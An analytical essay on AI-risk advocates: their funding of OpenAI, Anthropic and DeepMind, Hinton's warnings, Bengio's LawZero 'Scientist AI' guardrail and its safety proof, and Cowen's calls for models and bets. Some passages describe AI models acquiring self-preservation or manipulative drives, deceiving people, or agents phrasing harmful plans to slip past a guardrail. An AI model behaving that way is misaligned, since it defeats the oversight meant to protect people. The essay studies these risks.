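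Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has called AGI "by far the biggest risk" of this century. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that later published the pause letter. He also invested early in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large investment round, of $124 million. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, an essay by the philosopher Émile P. Torres, describes $25 million of that as a donation from Tallinn, but investors in such a round normally get shares for their money. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large donor to effective altruism, also helped fund Anthropic at its start.

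| Advocate's money | Sum | Total raised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk to OpenAI, 2016–2020 | $38 million | $133.2 million | 29% |
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, from 2017 | $30 million | $133.2 million | 23% |
| Tallinn to Anthropic, 2021 | $25 million | $124 million | 20% |

The second row assumes that OpenAI had received the whole grant by 2020. If so, Musk and Open Philanthropy together provided about half of the donations it received.

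### The criticism that they sped up the race

Torres argues that no group has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who warn about it. Tallinn funded two of the leading companies. Founders of several such companies, including Altman, Musk, Amodei and DeepMind's Shane Legg, had said that AGI might destroy humanity. Torres cites Noam Chomsky's remark that an easy way for the United States to reduce terror was to stop participating in it, and asks why anyone so afraid of the race would join it. Torres thinks governments should stop listening to these people.

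Critics fault Yudkowsky for inspiring others to build AI. Demis Hassabis and Legg spoke at his Singularity Summit in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. Hassabis then went to the house of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the summit, to ask for money, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Torres concedes that Altman was partly trolling.

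Landau-Taylor, who works at the research firm Bismarck Analysis, makes much the same case, but he sees no good reason to expect superintelligent AI soon, so he argues that the advocates have failed by their own standards. He says that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the rationalist movement, one of them the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might inspire people to build the AI the movement feared. He recalls that both thought this entirely plausible and that neither argued the benefits would outweigh the risk. He adds that from 2015 to 2022 leaders in effective altruism openly supported a pipeline of talented researchers to the AI laboratories.

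Yudkowsky has made the same criticism of Musk. In 2021 he wrote that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the damage OpenAI's launch did to humanity's chances of survival, because it ended an early spirit of cooperation among people working on AGI.

The trial exhibits support part of this, showing that the founders wanted a rival to Google from the beginning. In December 2016, Musk told colleagues at his company Neuralink that DeepMind was moving very fast, and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because the "sense of urgency is not as high". A year later he wanted "immediate and dramatic action" to keep Google from leaving everyone else behind. These are odd complaints from a man who thought the technology might kill everyone, unless he considered a Google victory the worst outcome.

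Open research could also help the leading company. In early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired from OpenAI to work at Tesla, warned him that a laboratory without enough money to compete with Google might make things worse by publishing its work, because Google could copy any advance and use it at scale.

Torres goes too far in suggesting that there would probably be no AGI race without these advocates. When Altman was looking for donors in October 2015, he expected Mark Zuckerberg to refuse because Facebook already had its own AI laboratory. Google was already pursuing AI too. The exhibits show that people worried about AI helped add one competitor to an existing field.

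The fact that these advocates built or funded AI does not mean governments should ignore them. Someone who helped to cause a danger may know more about it than a bystander. Torres has a better case for distrusting the remedies they propose, especially those that would give them more power.

### Would the companies have found the money anyway?

The usual defence is that safety-minded people at a leading company can influence how it works, that investors can give their profits away, and that an advocate's investment does little harm because the company would have found the money elsewhere.

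The last claim depends on a comparison that nobody can observe directly. If an advocate gives an amount $G$ and other people would have replaced a fraction $r$ of it, then the company ends up with only

$$(1-r)\,G$$

more than it would otherwise have had. With $r$ close to 1 the advocate has barely sped anything up. With $r$ close to 0 the advocate is responsible for nearly everything the money bought. Even money that other people would have replaced in full can matter if the replacement would have come a year later. The value of $r$ probably differed a lot from one round to the next.

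DeepMind's first investment was probably the hardest to replace. Hardly any investors cared about AGI in 2010, and Hassabis found Thiel through the small circle around the Singularity Summit. But there is no record of other investors turning DeepMind down, and Torres says only that the company might not have started, or might not have started when it did. Tallinn invested the year after Thiel, when DeepMind already had a prominent backer.

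Musk says that OpenAI would not exist without him, a claim that suited his lawsuit. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Musk vs. Altman* that Altman told Musk much the same in a 2023 text. Altman wrote this before the lawsuit and had no obvious legal reason to say it, although he may have been flattering a former ally. Musk probably contributed more than money to OpenAI's founding, since his fame helped with recruiting and he set the billion-dollar target.

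By late 2017 Musk's money, at least, was replaceable. When he withheld it, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs. That September Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, reported Altman as saying that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. This account is third-hand, but it suggests that OpenAI had another possible source of funding.

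There is less evidence about the effect of Open Philanthropy's own $30 million. Hoffman's help shows that OpenAI could find a donor at short notice, but not that it could have found another $30 million. Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was more than thirty times as large, so over a longer period the grant made little difference to OpenAI's budget. The grant may have mattered more in 2017 and 2018, when OpenAI depended on donations and its largest donor was leaving.

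By the time Anthropic raised its first round, companies were plainly willing to pay for this kind of research. Microsoft had put $3 billion into OpenAI by March 2021, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so someone else would probably have invested if Tallinn had not. But the next big investor was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, which put in $500 million. If other worried advocates would have replaced Tallinn's money, then the defence that someone else would have invested works for him alone and not for advocates as a group. Amazon later invested $4 billion, so commercial money was available in the end, but Anthropic may not have been able to get it in 2021.

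### Whether their money bought influence

An advocate who says an AI company would easily have found their money elsewhere is also conceding that a threat to withdraw it carries little weight. Musk made such a threat in 2017 and was assured that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, but eighteen months later it had a for-profit arm. Karnofsky apparently offered more money to get the same result, and did no better.

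Board seats are few, so a safety advocate who takes one keeps out someone indifferent to safety. This was the better argument for Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which came with a board seat, and it was tested hardest in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later testified that there had been concerns about his truthfulness. The board had the legal power to remove him, but Microsoft prepared to hire OpenAI's staff into a new subsidiary, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors had gone. Tallinn, who had invested in AI companies partly in the hope of making them safer, conceded afterwards that the crisis showed how fragile such voluntary arrangements are, and that the world should not rely on them.

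The board seat may have been useful despite one failed dismissal. A director may have changed smaller decisions that never came up in court, and OpenAI might have been more careless with different people on its board. But the defenders need to identify such a decision, and the trial documents mostly show safety-minded founders and donors losing arguments about OpenAI's structure.

Giving away the profits is a separate defence, and it works best when $r$ is high. Suppose an investor puts $25 million into an AI company, and other people would have supplied $20 million of it anyway. The company is only $5 million better off, but if the shares rise tenfold, the investor has $250 million to spend on safety research. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how much harm the extra $5 million does and how much good research the $250 million can buy. Holding the shares also gives the investor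 a reason to want the company to grow, which is awkward for someone who campaigns for a pause. Musk and Open Philanthropy could not use this defence for their gifts to OpenAI, because a donation earns no profits.

### The dilemma for critics

Musk's critics in court faulted him for giving too little to OpenAI, while Yudkowsky faulted him for helping to start it. These complaints came from different people, but a single critic could not consistently make both against the same advocate. If one more AI company makes catastrophe more likely, advocates who refuse to start or fund one are acting consistently with their warnings. If it doesn't, Torres's complaint against Tallinn fails, and critics can again ask why other advocates have not started or funded AI companies.

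An advocate who sincerely but wrongly thinks that building AI is dangerous may be passing up a chance to help. Even then, the critic should argue about whether building it is dangerous, since that is what they disagree about.

This excuse applies only to building frontier AI and investing in the companies that build it, not to other ways an advocate could spend time or money. Someone who refuses to invest $25 million in Anthropic could still spend it on research into detecting deception in AI models, on a campaign, or on a project such as Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, which is trying to build a safer kind of AI.

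Landau-Taylor would object to the campaign because he expects that if advocates convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, the government will develop AI for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies. If he is right, an advocate can speed up the race without building or funding anything. The story of DeepMind and OpenAI is only loosely relevant to this prediction about governments, since legislators, unlike investors, can pass restrictions. Landau-Taylor still thinks the arguments about AGI are more than strong enough to justify technical research into the problem. Fear of speeding up the race is therefore not a good enough reason for a wealthy advocate to fund none of that research.

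## Geoffrey Hinton, who campaigns, and Yoshua Bengio, who builds

Geoffrey Hinton helped invent the technology he now warns about. In 1986 he published an influential paper on backpropagation, a technique that lets a neural network (software loosely modelled on the brain) learn from its errors. In 2012 he and two students, including Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, built a network that recognised objects in images far more accurately than earlier programs. Google then bought their company for $44 million. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024.

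Hinton and Bengio have both built AI systems, so the criticism that safety advocates have never built one doesn't apply to them. Hinton's critics say instead that he spoke up too late and has no solution. Bengio shares Hinton's fears, but in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build a safer kind of AI.

### Why Hinton left Google

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after a decade there. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and "was leaving Google anyway". He timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the New York Times on 1 May. His account corrects the usual one, given by Fortune (2023), that he resigned specifically to share his concerns about unchecked AI.

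He had said something similar in an interview with Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, where he explained that he was finding technical work harder because it meant remembering so many fine details. He also wanted to escape the self-censorship that comes with working for any company, and to praise Google's conduct, which he could do more credibly from outside.

A Guardian interview that Technology Times republished suggests that Hinton could have stayed at Google in a well-paid ceremonial post. He therefore gave up something by leaving, but much less than someone who abandons a career halfway through, and his departure is weaker evidence of sincerity than the headlines implied. His move to Canada in 1987 is better evidence. In The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023), Bengio recalls that Hinton left an American university partly because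 the US military was paying for much of his work. Hinton also corrected a story that flattered him, which he would have had little reason to do if he were exaggerating his fears for effect.

### Whittaker's criticism

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, used to work at Google, where from 2017 she organised staff against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for US military drones. She left in 2019. She says Google forced her out, but the company says she chose to go. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who "didn't really show up" when Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others took real risks much earlier in their careers.

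Gebru and Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Google's managers told her to retract it or remove the authors' names. She asked who had reviewed the paper and how, and said she would leave later if Google did not tell her. Google ended her employment immediately on 2 December. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against her dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review. Independent Australia reports that Google fired Mitchell in 2021, after she had investigated for herself what happened to Gebru.

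Whittaker criticises Hinton for not backing colleagues whom Google punished for raising concerns. She argues that people who stay quiet in that situation are "tacitly endorsing" the punishment. She does not fault him for failing to build or fund anything, and she has little reason to blame him for doing too little about superintelligent AI, because she thinks the danger is largely made up.

Hinton did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment, but when CNN asked him about Gebru, he said her concerns were "rather different" from his and not as "existentially serious" as AI taking over. He also said that "it's easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first" (West Hawaii Today, 2023). Whittaker replied that leaving may be easier but is not more effective, because employees have a lot of power when they collectively refuse to do the work.

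Hinton's answer explains why he did not take up Gebru's cause, but Whittaker was complaining about how Google treated Gebru. He could have thought her worries minor and still objected when managers suppressed her research. Comparative advantage is not a good defence either, because signing a petition takes a minute, and a famous vice-president would have risked less by speaking up than almost anyone who did.

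Hinton has a better defence over Project Maven. He objected to Google's military work too, but he did not sign the protest letter that more than 4,000 of his colleagues signed. Instead he spoke to Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who he said was "a bit upset about it too", and Google did not pursue the work. Whittaker may therefore not have seen everything he did. Outsiders can't tell whether this conversation or the letter persuaded Google's leaders. Objecting in private also does little to protect colleagues who protest in public.

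Whittaker's point also matters for Hinton's cause, because an AI company's employees may be the first to see signs that a model is dangerous. Many will keep quiet if they expect to lose their jobs for saying so.

### Whether he spoke too late

Hinton spoke about the risk of AI takeover soon after he came to believe in it. According to Thalen's *Google’s ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, he had thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, and changed his mind within the year before he left Google. He told Lazarus that he was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. He also realised that copies of a digital system can instantly share what any one of them learns, which brains can't do.

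It is harder to say whether Hinton should have believed it sooner. After leaving Google, he said this stage of AI "was not foreseeable", but Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had been warning about superintelligent AI for two decades. Bengio has judged himself more harshly. In the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had long minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought the work was unsafe. He blamed "motivated reasoning", which let him believe what he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved.

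Hinton had much the same incentives but has not made the same confession. He told Zhao that he doesn't feel guilty regret, which he said is for people who knew at the time that they were doing wrong. That is a good answer to an accusation of bad faith, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, which can mislead people without their knowing it.

### "I'm not a policy guy"

Hinton defends offering no solution by saying that his job is to warn. "I'm not a policy guy," he told the Guardian in 2023 (Royle, 2023, *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*). He said he wished he had an answer as simple as telling people to stop burning carbon, but he could not see one. In 2025, aged 77, he told Zhao that he was "a bit old" for further research and that his mission was "warning people about the risks of AI".

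Judged by comparative advantage, Hinton was right to leave research to others, because he thought he was no longer much good at the research he gave up to campaign. He also says that AI would have arrived only "a week or two" later without him. That seems too modest, since he persisted with neural networks when most of the industry had given up on them. But if he is right, a few more years of his research would make almost no difference.

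Hinton is much harder to replace as a campaigner than as a researcher. In the week he left Google, he was turning down an interview every two minutes, and the White House, two US senators and Elon Musk wanted to speak to him. A talented young researcher might have matched the research Hinton could do at 75, but could not have got those meetings.

The lack of a solution is a more serious problem, because a warning is only useful if somebody can act on it. Hinton refused to sign the 2023 pause letter, saying the research would happen in China instead (Connecticut Public, 2023). Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but worried that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help (Fortune, 2023).

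Hinton replied that he wanted the people who best understand AI to think hard about the problem. The person who notices a danger need not be the one who fixes it. But this defence would look much weaker if nobody else had taken up the work.

### Hinton's campaign since 2023

Hinton has since made proposals of his own. In 2025 he began to argue that companies should give AI "maternal instincts". The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, who cares about the baby and can't bear to hear it cry. He thinks an AI that cared about people like this would keep caring even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would not choose to stop loving their children. If one such AI went wrong, he thinks others would have to restrain it.

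This describes the motives a safe AI would have, but developers would still have to work out how to instil them. At a New York conference in May 2026, Hinton suggested choosing training data as carefully as parents choose what a child learns to read from (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that language models are "interactive fiction", not beings.

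Hinton has also become more willing to ask for restrictions. He declined to sign the pause letter but later joined Bengio in a global call to ban the development of superintelligence. He now talks more about economics too, and predicts that rich people will use AI to replace workers. His experience of building neural networks gives him less authority on that subject.

He still warns audiences in person. In November 2025 he attended the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Lichtenberg reported that at the New York conference the following May, Hinton guessed that AI would get "much more intelligent than us" and complained that nobody was putting much effort into making it care about people.

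### Why Bengio started building

Bengio tried campaigning first. He was the lead signatory of the pause letter, but the companies did not pause. Patriquin (2026) writes in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that Bengio realised public warnings were not enough, and in spring 2024 began the work that became LawZero. He was in a better position to do this than Hinton because he is about sixteen years younger and had founded Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal. LawZero began at Mila, and many LawZero researchers have connections to the institute.

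Bengio also kept campaigning. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed in 2026, according to his website. In September 2026 he said humanity was "losing control" of AI (AFP, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). In an open letter the next month, he urged employees who put safety first to leave frontier developers.

### How Scientist AI would work

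LawZero wants to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions without having goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger in today's models to how companies train them. Models first learn to imitate human writing, and in doing so may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people approve of, which can teach them to influence people instead of informing them. The proposed alternative has three stages.

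Software first marks each statement in the training data as either an established fact, such as a direct measurement or a proof, or something that somebody said. For example, "Red is the best color" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Red is the best color'". A model can then learn about people from their boasts, lies and threats without accepting those statements as true or copying them.

Next, developers train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with some initial beliefs and updating them on all the data. For a statement $y$ in a context $x$, the aim is

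$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate, $P_0$ stands for the initial beliefs and $D_n$ is the set of $n$ marked statements. If the data show that someone claimed X, the system must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation, alongside others such as that the speaker was lying. Users can therefore ask whether X is true, instead of what people tend to say about it.

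Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. If developers kept whichever version's forecasts came true most often, they might select one that manipulated people to make its forecasts come true. Such manipulation can't improve a version's score on a fixed set of past data.

Finally, separate code uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before it releases an answer or lets another AI act, it compares the chance of harm if the action goes ahead, $p_1$, with the chance if it does not, $p_0$. It blocks the action if

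$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people set in advance. Suppose an action would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%. The difference is about 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would block it.

### What the safety proof leaves open

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

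$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If all the Predictors that could arise at random were sorted into groups whose members do equally well on the training objective, $R$ would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the most by which training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Those figures are invented, and the real ones are hard to know. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, and random errors rarely fit together. They argue that $C$ is small because training does not reward causing harm. These arguments are plausible, but they are not measurements. The researchers also concede that a model might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which their method would not reveal.

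The paper also lacks a finished algorithm for marking the data, though it sets out what the software must do. This is a large omission because the rest of the design depends on separating facts from claims across a huge amount of text.

The proof also doesn't cover human misuse, honest mistakes or attempts to trick the Predictor. Such attempts matter a lot for LawZero's first intended product, a guardrail for other companies' AI agents, because an agent with a harmful plan would have good reason to describe it in whatever way got it past the guardrail. Émile Torres's criticism of Jaan Tallinn, that worried people end up advancing the technology they fear, also applies to LawZero to some extent, since a developer could build a more capable agent around an accurate Predictor.

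### LawZero's money, staff and results

LawZero started with 15 staff and nearly $30 million. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) lists Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute among the donors. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, until the end of 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Gates Foundation gave a grant in August 2025, and the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing power in July 2026. By then LawZero had about 40 staff, and its co-president Sam Ramadori thought it could reach 100 within a year.

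In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised far more. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) gives the sum as C$300 million, although LawZero (2026) announced "up to" that amount. The money will help pay for a Berlin office, more researchers and dedicated computing in Canada. LawZero says it is a non-profit partly to protect it from government pressure, but that pressure may be harder to resist once two governments are its largest funders.

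The results so far are mostly theoretical. The main one is the safety paper, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with experiments still to come. In July 2026 LawZero had not settled on a product. It also had no complete Scientist AI to test, because it had not finished the algorithm for marking the data.

### What each man's choice has achieved

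Hinton has been heard, but it is much harder to show that any law or company policy exists because of him. He spoke out roughly a month after the pause letter, when governments were already paying attention. That week, the White House met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss AI safety. The companies did not slow down either. Hinton told Zhao that the biggest change since he left Google was that even more money was going into AI.

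Bengio can point to an organisation, a research team and a published argument that other scientists can check. Nobody knows yet whether Scientist AI will work, or whether frontier developers would use it if it did. The C$300 million shows that two governments found him convincing, which is some evidence that the project is promising but doesn't show that it works.

Bengio's campaigning may also have helped him raise the money. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had appeared at public events with him before the government committed the funds. Hinton's warnings may have made ministers more receptive too, but there is no way to measure how much.

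Judging the two men only by visible products would favour Bengio, but it would be unfair to Hinton because successful advocacy often leaves no product. Other advocates would find it hard to use Hinton's defence, which depends on his being past his best as a researcher and having access to presidents and senators. Neither applies to a 30-year-old programmer with a small following.

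## Tyler Cowen's demand that advocates publish models and trade on their beliefs

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, wants people who fear AI to publish formal models of the danger, put their work through peer review, and hold investments that would pay off if they were right. He does not ask them to build AI or fund a laboratory, and an advocate without Hinton's fame or Bengio's institute can still write a paper or buy a financial option. The papers would show whether advocates can reason carefully about the risk, and the investments would show whether they believe their own conclusions.

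### Whether anyone had a model

In May 2023 Cowen discussed AI with the economist Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk. According to a summary he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain. He told Roberts that people afraid of covid or climate change could point to many models and test them against data. In about 20 years of serious talk about AI and existential risk, he said, "there isn't a single model done. Period." He said people had instead written very long pieces online that piled up arguments and raised anxiety.

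Cowen's critics quickly named some models. Ajeya Cotra had estimated when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train an AI that transforms the economy, using the human brain as one guide to how much they will need. Tom Davidson had estimated how long AI will take to go from doing a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to doing all of them. David Roodman had fitted a curve to thousands of years of world output and found that growth on the same pattern would become explosive within decades.

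These are models of the arrival of powerful AI, or of the growth it might bring. None of them calculates the chance that such an AI would kill anyone, as a reader pointed out when the critics listed them. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* comes closer to what Cowen wanted. Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps, from someone being able to build AI that plans and acts in the world by 2070 to that AI permanently disempowering humanity, and gave each step a probability on condition that the earlier ones had happened:

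$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

Carlsmith's model gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, which he later raised to more than 10%. So Cowen was wrong if by a model he meant a set of explicit premises with numbers attached. He was closer to the truth if he meant a model tested against data, because Carlsmith's numbers are personal judgments. Researchers can test some steps of a model of extinction, such as how often trained systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, although there are no past human extinctions to test the whole model against.

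The lack of a tested model does not make the danger small, as Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had argued against Cowen earlier that spring. Cowen had stressed how little anyone can predict about a technology this new. Alexander answered that people who cannot predict what AI will do have no grounds for expecting it to be safe.

### AI 2027 and peer review

In April 2025 Alexander and several forecasters at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story with pages of supporting calculations. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The forecasters gave 2027 as the most likely year for the arrival of such an AI, although their median dates were "somewhat longer", as the psychologist Steven Pinker noted in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

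Two months later titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, published a long critique of the calculations. The forecasters had measured AI's progress by its time horizon, the number of hours a person would need for the tasks it can complete. They gave about a 40% probability to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts.

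A short calculation shows why. Suppose the first doubling takes $T$ months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

$$T\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10\,T$$

If $T$ is four months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether the AI starts with tasks that take an hour or a second. Forecasters who choose this curve therefore determine most of their answer before they look at what today's AI can do. Titotal did not object to exploring "one very narrow slice of the possibility space", but thought the forecasters had not shown that it was the right one.

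Cowen quoted these passages in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), called the critique excellent, and took it as vindication of his long-standing call for peer review and formal modelling. One of the forecast's defenders was baffled that anyone could take a harsh critique of a document as proof that it should have gone to a journal. Something like peer review was already happening, since Eli Lifland, who had worked on the model, checked titotal's critique for errors before it came out. He also published a revised model, which titotal said addressed some of the objections but not most.

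A reader who sided with Cowen replied that the timing of criticism matters. A journal's editor would have picked independent, anonymous reviewers, and the forecasters could have fixed the curve before anyone relied on it. Far fewer people will read the critique than the story, and many of the story's readers will have seen the long technical appendices and assumed the calculations were sound.

The blogger dynomight gives some support to this reply in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*. He remembers everyone cheering the forecast, then booing it and calling for peer review when the critique appeared. He also says he would need at least a couple of weeks to form a technical opinion worth caring about. Few readers will spend that long, so someone has to be assigned to evaluate the forecast. But journal reviewers rarely spend two weeks on a paper either, and titotal's critique was probably more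 thorough than any review a journal would have obtained.

The errors titotal criticised were in estimates of when AI would reach a certain level of skill, so the dispute was again about when AI would arrive. Cowen's headline about "AI doom circles" suggests that these errors undermined the case for doom, but correcting every curve would not have shown whether a superintelligent AI would kill people. A badly justified curve also does not show that the date is wrong, since forecasters can reach a roughly correct date through poor reasoning.

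### What a put option is worth to someone who expects extinction

Cowen's financial demand is meant to test whether advocates believe what they say. Someone who expects a disaster can sell shares short, by borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. They can also buy a put option, which is the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date and becomes valuable if the market crashes. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen told worriers to buy puts. He wrote that short positions "reveal your true soul", and suggested that those who would not buy puts might have deeper intuitions at odds with their stated views. When people ask why they should have to gamble, he answers that a put is a hedge, given their other views.

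A hedge is useful only if its owner can spend the payout. Fire insurance works because most people survive the fire that destroys their house, but a put option that pays out on the day everyone dies is worthless. The value of a put to someone who expects AI to kill everyone therefore depends on whether share prices fall early enough to leave time to spend the money.

Suppose that $300 buys a one-year put on $10,000 of shares, with the right to sell them for $8,000. In an ordinary year the put pays $250 on average, since options, like insurance, tend to cost more than they return. If investors see an AI catastrophe coming, the shares fall to $3,000 and the put pays $5,000. Let $p$ be the chance of extinction that year and $a$ the chance that, if extinction is coming, prices fall in time. The put is then worth

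$$V = (1-p)\times 250 + p \times a \times 5000$$

Alexander has estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without giving a date. One in five, spread over ten years, is about 2% a year. If $a$ is 10%, the put is worth $255 to someone with that belief, so buying it loses $45 on average. It breaks even only if $a$ is at least 55%. For someone who thinks the chance of extinction this year is 10%, the put breaks even once $a$ reaches 15%. Cowen's demand is therefore reasonable for people who expect AI to cause a series of worsening public disasters very soon, but much less so for people who expect extinction later or without warning.

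Many advocates expect a catastrophe to come without warning. At a conference in Berkeley in 2024, several told Cowen that a deceptive AI would take everyone by surprise. He replied in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that if markets will not fall even partly in advance, neither events nor further thought about the arguments will persuade any marginal investors. He added that a believer who profited from trading on this belief could send the money to Somalia and relieve suffering there for a few years before the end.

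This reply is awkward for advocates, whose work is persuading people. But an investor could be fully persuaded and still hold shares, because many people who worry about AI expect it to make companies enormously profitable before it kills anyone. In *AI 2027*, the Dow Jones index passes one million, 20 times its value in November 2026, before AI exterminates humanity. Shares bought for $10,000 at the start would by then be worth $200,000, though the investor would have little time left to spend it, while a short position of the same size would have lost $190,000 if the broker had not closed it long before.

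People who worry about AI have tended to invest in line with their beliefs. The political writer Matthew Yglesias reports in his newsletter Slow Boring that AI safety people have mostly given him bullish investment advice. He followed their advice to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, but not their advice to get a job at Anthropic for the stock. Some recommend buying large amounts of call options that pay only if the whole market rises steeply. Cynics treat holdings such as Nvidia and Anthropic stock as a motive for exaggerating the danger, a theory that Alexander (2026) rejects in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

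Cowen does not count such holdings, because someone can be totally wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on shares. He is right about an ordinary index fund, which millions of people own for their pensions. But an option that expires worthless unless the market soars is better evidence of sincerity, because a buyer who doesn't believe the market will soar expects to lose money. Even so, the option shows only a belief that AI will be very profitable, which plenty of people who think AI is safe also hold.

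### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect if they are right, and buying puts has the same problem. Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky solved it by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first. In January 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

If interest is ignored, Yudkowsky breaks even when his expected repayment is $100, that is, when the chance of doom is 50%. But he has had the use of the money for 13 years. If he could earn a return of $r$ a year above inflation, the break-even probability $p$ satisfies

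$$100\,(1+r)^{13} = 200\,(1-p)$$

With a return of 2% a year, $p$ is about 35%. At 5.5%, $p$ is about zero, because $100 would double by 2030 anyway. In effect, Caplan lent Yudkowsky the money at 5.5% above inflation, with the debt cancelled if the world ends. Anyone paying a higher rate than that on a credit card would have gained by taking the same deal, even without believing in doom.

The bet is thus weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes. The stakes are also far too small to be what psychologists would call a costly signal, an act that people would avoid unless they meant it. Larger stakes would create another problem, because Caplan has to trust Yudkowsky to have $200 in 2030, and with $200,000 at stake a sensible sceptic would ask for security. If the believer has to lock up $200,000 to receive $100,000, they have less to spend before they expect the world to end than if they had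 never made the bet.

### Borrowing and interest rates

A more natural trade for someone who expects extinction is to borrow from people who don't expect it and spend the money now. Suppose a bank lends $10,000 at 4% above inflation, with nothing due for 20 years. The borrower will then owe $21,911 in today's money, but will repay nothing if humanity goes extinct first.

| Chance of extinction within 20 years | Expected repayment | Equivalent interest rate |
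|---|---|---|
| 0% | $21,911 | 4.0% |
| 20% | $17,529 | 2.8% |
| 50% | $10,956 | 0.5% |
| 90% | $2,191 | −7.3% |

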